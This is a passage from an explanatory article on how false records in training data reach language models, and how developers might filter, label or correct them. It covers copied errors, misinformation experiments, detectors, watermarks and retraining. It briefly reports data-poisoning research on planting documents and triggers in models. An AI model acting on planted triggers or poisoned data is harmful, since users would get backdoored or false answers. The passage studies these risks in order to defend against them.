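Scattered errors also do less harm to a model than the same number of copied ones, because no single wrong answer becomes common. Suppose half the pages about a lake give the true depth and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong ones. The true depth is then ten times as common as any single error, and a model that picks the most common answer will get it right. If the other half had all copied a wrong depth of "214 meters" from one gazetteer, the two answers would be tied.

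In an extreme case, Schnoes and colleagues found that the label "mandelate racemase" was mostly wrong in one protein database. A model trained on those records would be learning from a consistent pattern of errors, with correct labels in the minority.

The effect of model size is less clear. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which probably helps them pick up both rare facts and rare errors. But Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to poison a model did not differ between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In Krestnikov's work, only the largest model resisted random mistakes.

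### What a model does with a falsehood it has learned

A model trained on false statements may repeat them when asked directly but seldom use them when answering related questions. To measure this, Tian and Rizoiu invented a game in which a simple program picks a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is among four named cities. After training on false statements, nearly all the direct answers were wrong, but the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with a model trained on the true statements.

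The reverse also happened. After training on 500 false statements per fact, one small model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, yet those 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the program switched from the true capital to the false one. A test that asked only for the capital would have missed these switches. Later training on the true statements restored the models' direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

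The comparison with truthful training also helps to separate the effect of a particular falsehood from general decline. One model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.39 percentage points after it trained on false capitals, but nearly all of that loss came from the additional training itself, during which a model forgets some of what it knew. The model that trained on true capitals lost almost as much, and the difference of 0.31 points could easily be chance.

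Tian and Rizoiu also tested the effect of real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Actually, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained one group of models on text that included 100 passages from the misleading posts, which made up 1.76% of the total. They trained other models on corrected posts or unrelated text.

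They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the misleading posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for the corrected posts and 1 for the unrelated text. The count ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers across training runs on the misleading posts, but no run on the other texts had more than one. The answers often repeated the story without the inflated number, so an audit that searched for "183 arrests" would have missed them.

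### Why a fact with one source is most exposed

Together, these results suggest that whether a model learns a fact correctly depends on how much of the text about that fact is false, rather than how much of all the training text is false. A hundred pages naming the wrong capital of France would be far outnumbered by correct ones. But the true depth of Lake Ormsund might appear on only one page, in an old survey. If an encyclopedia and a travel site copy "214 meters" from the gazetteer, the false figure outnumbers the true one three to one. None of the experiments varied this ratio for real facts in a large model, so the conclusion remains a reasonable inference.

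The lake's true depth can be lost even if nobody publishes a false one. Kalai and colleagues showed that models tend to get arbitrary facts wrong if those facts appear only once in their training data, so a model may guess the depth even if it was trained on the survey. If it then writes pages about lakes that later models are trained on, the true depth will also be among the first facts those pages leave out.

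But a single false page also has little effect. The belief rate of 0.08 after one document suggests that a model would usually not learn the wrong depth from the gazetteer alone. The risk is greatest for facts that have hardly any accurate text about them but are interesting enough for other sites to copy the error. Bixonimania is a more extreme case, because there was no true account of the disease until someone exposed the hoax.

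### From the laboratory to a database record

A wrong database record usually has far fewer copies than the false documents in these experiments, and it makes up a much smaller share of the training text. The bushfire passages made up about one token in 57. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so a 500-token page would make up about one token in 30 billion.

The timing of exposure to false text also matters. Most of these researchers trained a finished model on a concentrated dose of false text. A false record on the web would be mixed with other training data, and the model would then be trained on much more text. Souly and colleagues found in one experiment that further training on clean text slowly weakened what a model had learned from planted documents. Their main experiment was the most realistic in this respect because it scattered the documents throughout training, but it tested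 a trigger rather than a fact.

Other differences make errors in real records more dangerous than those planted in experiments. A developer may train a model on articles from a trusted source such as Wikipedia more often than on ordinary web pages. Database records also share a format and can contain thousands of errors of the same kind, whereas most experiments plant a few dozen unrelated claims. The leading commercial models are probably much larger than most of the models in these studies, so they may memorize more of the rare errors.

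The case of "vegetative electron microscopy" suggests that the laboratory numbers may be too high for some errors. The phrase was still rare when OpenAI trained GPT-3, but the model consistently used it to continue passages from the badly scanned papers. Training a model to continue a familiar text is much easier than training it to treat a claim as true. A model could therefore complete a wrong record when a user pasted in the first half, even if no test showed that it treated the record as true.

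## Keeping errors out of training data and removing them later

A developer who wants to keep false records out of a model has to find them among trillions of words, a growing share of which are written by AI. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. They sampled 5.1 million pages collected since 2019 by Common Crawl, the archive many developers train on, and skipped pages with little text.

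### Why the estimates differ

Other recent estimates range from 10% to 50%, partly because researchers counted different things. The highest comes from the marketing agency Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers only newly published English articles. It finds that AI mainly wrote about half of them, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) classifies whole websites and finds that 20.9% of those archived between January and July 2026 were mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022.

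In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI writing on 10% of English pages archived in July 2026. Many of the archived pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* gives the same figure for new websites in mid-2025. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, according to Pew's methodology, and these may not be typical.

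The gap between Pew's 10% and the 24% from Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector, Open Pangram, and Visokay and colleagues found an even higher share, 33%, for English-only pages. They corrected for the detector's errors and Pew did not. But the detector caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text in their tests, so correcting for misses would raise Pew's figure only to about 14%. The rest of the gap may come from the choice of pages and text, since Pew analyzed all the text on a page, while Visokay and colleagues analyzed only the main text of longer pages. The two studies agree much more closely on the trend.

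AI-written pages are not necessarily less accurate than others. The study that The Decoder describes found no significant evidence that more AI text went with lower factual accuracy. AI text is also less common in some places where developers might look for reliable information. Visokay and colleagues estimate its share at 6% for .edu and .gov pages, almost 30% for .com pages, and 12% for the most heavily linked sites, which include Wikimedia.

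### Training only on older text

A developer could avoid nearly all AI text by using only pages archived before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *DatedGPT* (2026) points out that a page can be older than its archive date, so one collected in 2015 may be from the 1990s. That does not matter for this purpose, because a page archived before the release cannot contain text written after it.

However, the model would have no information from the past four years, including every correction that editors and curators have made. It would also learn the older errors. The mislabeled soybean protein and the badly scanned papers behind "vegetative electron microscopy" were both online long before 2022.

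Developers have not taken this approach. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists developers' stated training cutoffs for current models, which run from June 2024 to June 2026. It would be more practical to keep the old archive as a base and be stricter about newer pages.

### AI-text detectors and false alarms

Stricter filtering could include running newer pages through an AI-text detector. The best commercial detectors do well on ordinary articles. In Graphite's tests, three of them wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of pre-ChatGPT articles as AI-generated and missed at most 2% of articles written by three recent models.

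Even a low error rate causes trouble when AI text is rare. Let *p* be the share of records that AI wrote, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human-written records that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are wrong is

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*).

Suppose AI wrote 200 of a database's 10,000 records, and a detector catches 72% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,800 written by humans. It will flag 144 AI records and 98 human ones, so about 40% of its flags are wrong, and it will miss 56 AI records. If it wrongly flags 4.5% of human records instead, about 75% of its flags are wrong.

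The higher false-alarm rate is realistic. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a standard test, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages archived before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. These false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Reference databases use many templates, so their records may be especially prone to false alarms.

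He, Govindan and colleagues got better results by combining the scores of 15 pages from each site. In tests, their method mislabeled 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of machine-written ones. It mislabeled a site that hosts the Bible, because detectors tend to classify text that language models predict well as machine-written. Classifying whole sites also doesn't help find a few hundred AI records in an otherwise human-written gazetteer.

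Formatting can mislead a detector too. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) reversed 20% to 27% of one public detector's correct decisions by changing only the line breaks in machine-written abstracts. Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text in a test of languages other than English. Detectors may therefore be least useful for small languages, where machine translation can make up much of the available text.

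It is unclear whether removing AI text makes a model more accurate. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) developed a score for whole collections of text, based on variety of vocabulary, use of rare phrases, and how much several small models' estimates of the text's predictability differ. When they trained a model on contaminated collections, they found no loss of accuracy, so filtering had nothing to recover. They also warn against removing more text than AI wrote. The experiment was small, but its result is plausible because detectors are designed to identify machine writing rather than false statements, and would remove an accurate article that a chatbot had polished while leaving in a hoax written by a person.

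### Watermarks and signed provenance

A watermark can identify AI text more reliably than style can. In one common design, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary in half before each word, and the model chooses more often from one half. Anyone with the key can count the favored words. A 200-word human text should contain about 100 of them, give or take seven, so 140 would be very strong evidence of the watermark.

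Copying text word for word preserves its watermark, but paraphrasing or translating it replaces the words that carry the watermark. Database entries are also usually too short to contain a detectable watermark, as with "214 meters" or "mandelate racemase", even if a watermarked model wrote them. A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text, because people who run open models on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

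With signed provenance, a publisher attaches a file's history to the file and adds a cryptographic signature, which stops matching if anyone alters the contents. The signature applies to the whole file, so it is lost when a volunteer copies a single fact, such as a lake's depth, into a gazetteer. It also shows only who vouched for the file, so both studies of the invented condition bixonimania could have carried valid signatures.

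### Weighting sources and checking claims

Many developers filter web text by quality. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered text did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random selection. The filtering used a language model's quality scores for sample pages. This kind of filtering can remove spam and gibberish, but a fabricated record with neat formatting and a full reference would probably score well.

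Strict filters also remove a lot of text. Two widely used collections discard about 90% of their pages, according to *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025). *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) notes anecdotal evidence that developers with more computing power benefit from looser filters, and tests models on junk such as random strings and documents with shuffled words. Tolerance of such junk would be weak evidence that models can tolerate false records, because a random string does not contradict any fact.

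Giving trusted sources more weight can help when a falsehood has many copies. If one survey gives the true depth of Lake Ormsund and three websites have copied a wrong figure, counting the survey five times would make the correct figure outnumber the wrong one five to three. But the developer has to know which source deserves the extra weight. Removing duplicates also helps, although it works best on exact copies and may miss reworded ones.

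Checking each claim against independent sources would address false claims directly. Suppose every 50 tokens contain one checkable claim and each check costs a tenth of a cent. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) puts the open training collection Dolma at around 3 trillion tokens, of which 4.3 billion come from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Checking the whole collection would cost about $60 million, compared with $86,000 for the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text alone.

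Checking whether sources are independent is harder. Three protein databases with the same wrong label may have copied it from one record, so a program that counts agreeing sources would accept it. A rule requiring two independent sources would remove the survey of Lake Ormsund, which is the only accurate source on the lake. A better rule might be to remove a claim only when a stronger source contradicts it.

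### Carrying evidence labels and retractions into the training set

Databases often include information that helps developers decide which records to trust. UniProt marks the records that experts have reviewed, and evidence codes distinguish experimental findings from automated predictions. A program that extracts plain text from web pages can easily lose these labels. Developers could instead take records from the database's own files, and either leave out those with the weakest evidence or state the evidence in the training text, as in "a program predicted this function from sequence similarity". AlphaFunctor performed well after training first on reviewed proteins, which suggests that selecting records this way can work, at least for a specialized model.

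Retractions are simpler to apply because Crossref distributes Retraction Watch's list of retracted papers for free, and a developer can match its DOIs against the papers in a training set. Matching would have removed the *Cureus* article on dark circles, but only after the 16 months the journal took to retract it. It would miss nearly all papers with invented references, because journals have seldom retracted them. Blog posts and news stories that repeat a retracted finding, and most other copies of it, have no DOI to match.

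### Synthetic text that improves a model

A developer who removed all machine-written text would also lose some useful material. Su and colleagues found that rephrasing web pages with language models, together with looser filtering, gave a better balance between the quality and amount of training text. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reports that its own rephrased collection substantially outperformed other public ones. It adds that synthetic data offers "no silver bullet" and that good results depend on getting many choices right at once.

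Rephrasing training text can help because it presents the same information in clearer or more varied forms, but it does the same for errors. If a source page wrongly gives a lake's depth as 214 meters, ten rephrased versions will state that figure in ten different ways, and a model can learn the error more firmly from varied wordings than from identical copies.

The rephrasing model may also add facts that are not in the source document. *DatedGPT* limits this by generating training questions and answers that use only words from that document. This should exclude most invented names and dates, though a model can still combine the document's words into a false sentence.

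### What developers disclose

Outsiders can seldom tell which of these measures a developer has used. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 models or groups of models on 24 points about training, such as where the data came from and how the developer processed it. Those released with training code and data, or enough information to reproduce them, averaged 16 points, while those released with little beyond the parameters averaged five. Developers often disclosed less about a newer model than about its predecessor; scores fell in 11 of 24 such comparisons and rose in six.

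A low score means that a developer's documents don't describe its filtering well enough, though the developer may still have filtered its data. For example, Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens, but Willison (2026) found almost nothing of interest about the training data in the accompanying document. No leading developer seems to publish how much AI-written text or how many retracted papers it has removed.

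The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the main sources and any synthetic data. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires a similar overview. Developers can comply with both laws without saying whether they checked the text for false claims.

### Why corrections do not reach a trained model

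A trained model has no connection to the pages it learned from. An editor can quickly correct a gazetteer page, but the model has no record of which parameters the old version changed, so the correction cannot be carried over to the model.

The next model may learn an error even after the page has been corrected. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers typically train on many archived snapshots of the web together. If a page was wrong in 20 snapshots and right in the next four, the wrong version is five times as common. Removing near-duplicates across snapshots reduces the imbalance but may delete the correction, because the two versions may differ by only a single number. Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month, partly because removing them across months could delete pages where only a few key facts had changed.

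A model's stated cutoff can also make it seem more current than it is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses a model's answers to estimate the dates at which its knowledge of events changes. For Claude Sonnet 4, it found changes around February 2023 and December 2024, although the stated cutoff was January 2025. A correction made just before the cutoff may have had little effect on what the model learned.

### Retraining, editing and retrieval

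The most thorough remedy is to remove the false record and all its copies from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but no developer would do this to correct an error about one lake. Updating an existing model takes less computing. Li and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly snapshots, one after another, mixing in older text so that the models did not forget it. The updated models predicted text nearly as well as a series retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computing.

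If the older text contains the error, each update trains the model on it again. Li and colleagues also found that repeating old text made models worse on fast-changing subjects such as the programming library PyTorch. But they measured how well models predicted text, not whether particular errors disappeared.

A developer can instead train the model further on the correct statement. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with false capitals, this corrected the direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

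Editing changes selected parameters directly and, as Han and colleagues found, can also affect answers to related questions. Some of these effects are necessary, since a model that learns the correct depth of a lake should also stop calling it one of the deepest in the country, but the edit must not change answers about other lakes. Unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain text, has a similar difficulty. The developer has to ask the model many indirect questions to find out whether the falsehood is gone or the model has only stopped stating it in the usual words.

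The fastest way to fix a chatbot's answer is usually to have it retrieve a corrected record, as happened with bixonimania. The false fact stays in the model's parameters, so the fix works only when the chatbot searches and finds the corrected page before an uncorrected copy. For a single wrong record, it makes sense for a developer to supply the correction through retrieval immediately and remove the old versions from the next model's training data. The developer can then test that model for the error with search switched off.
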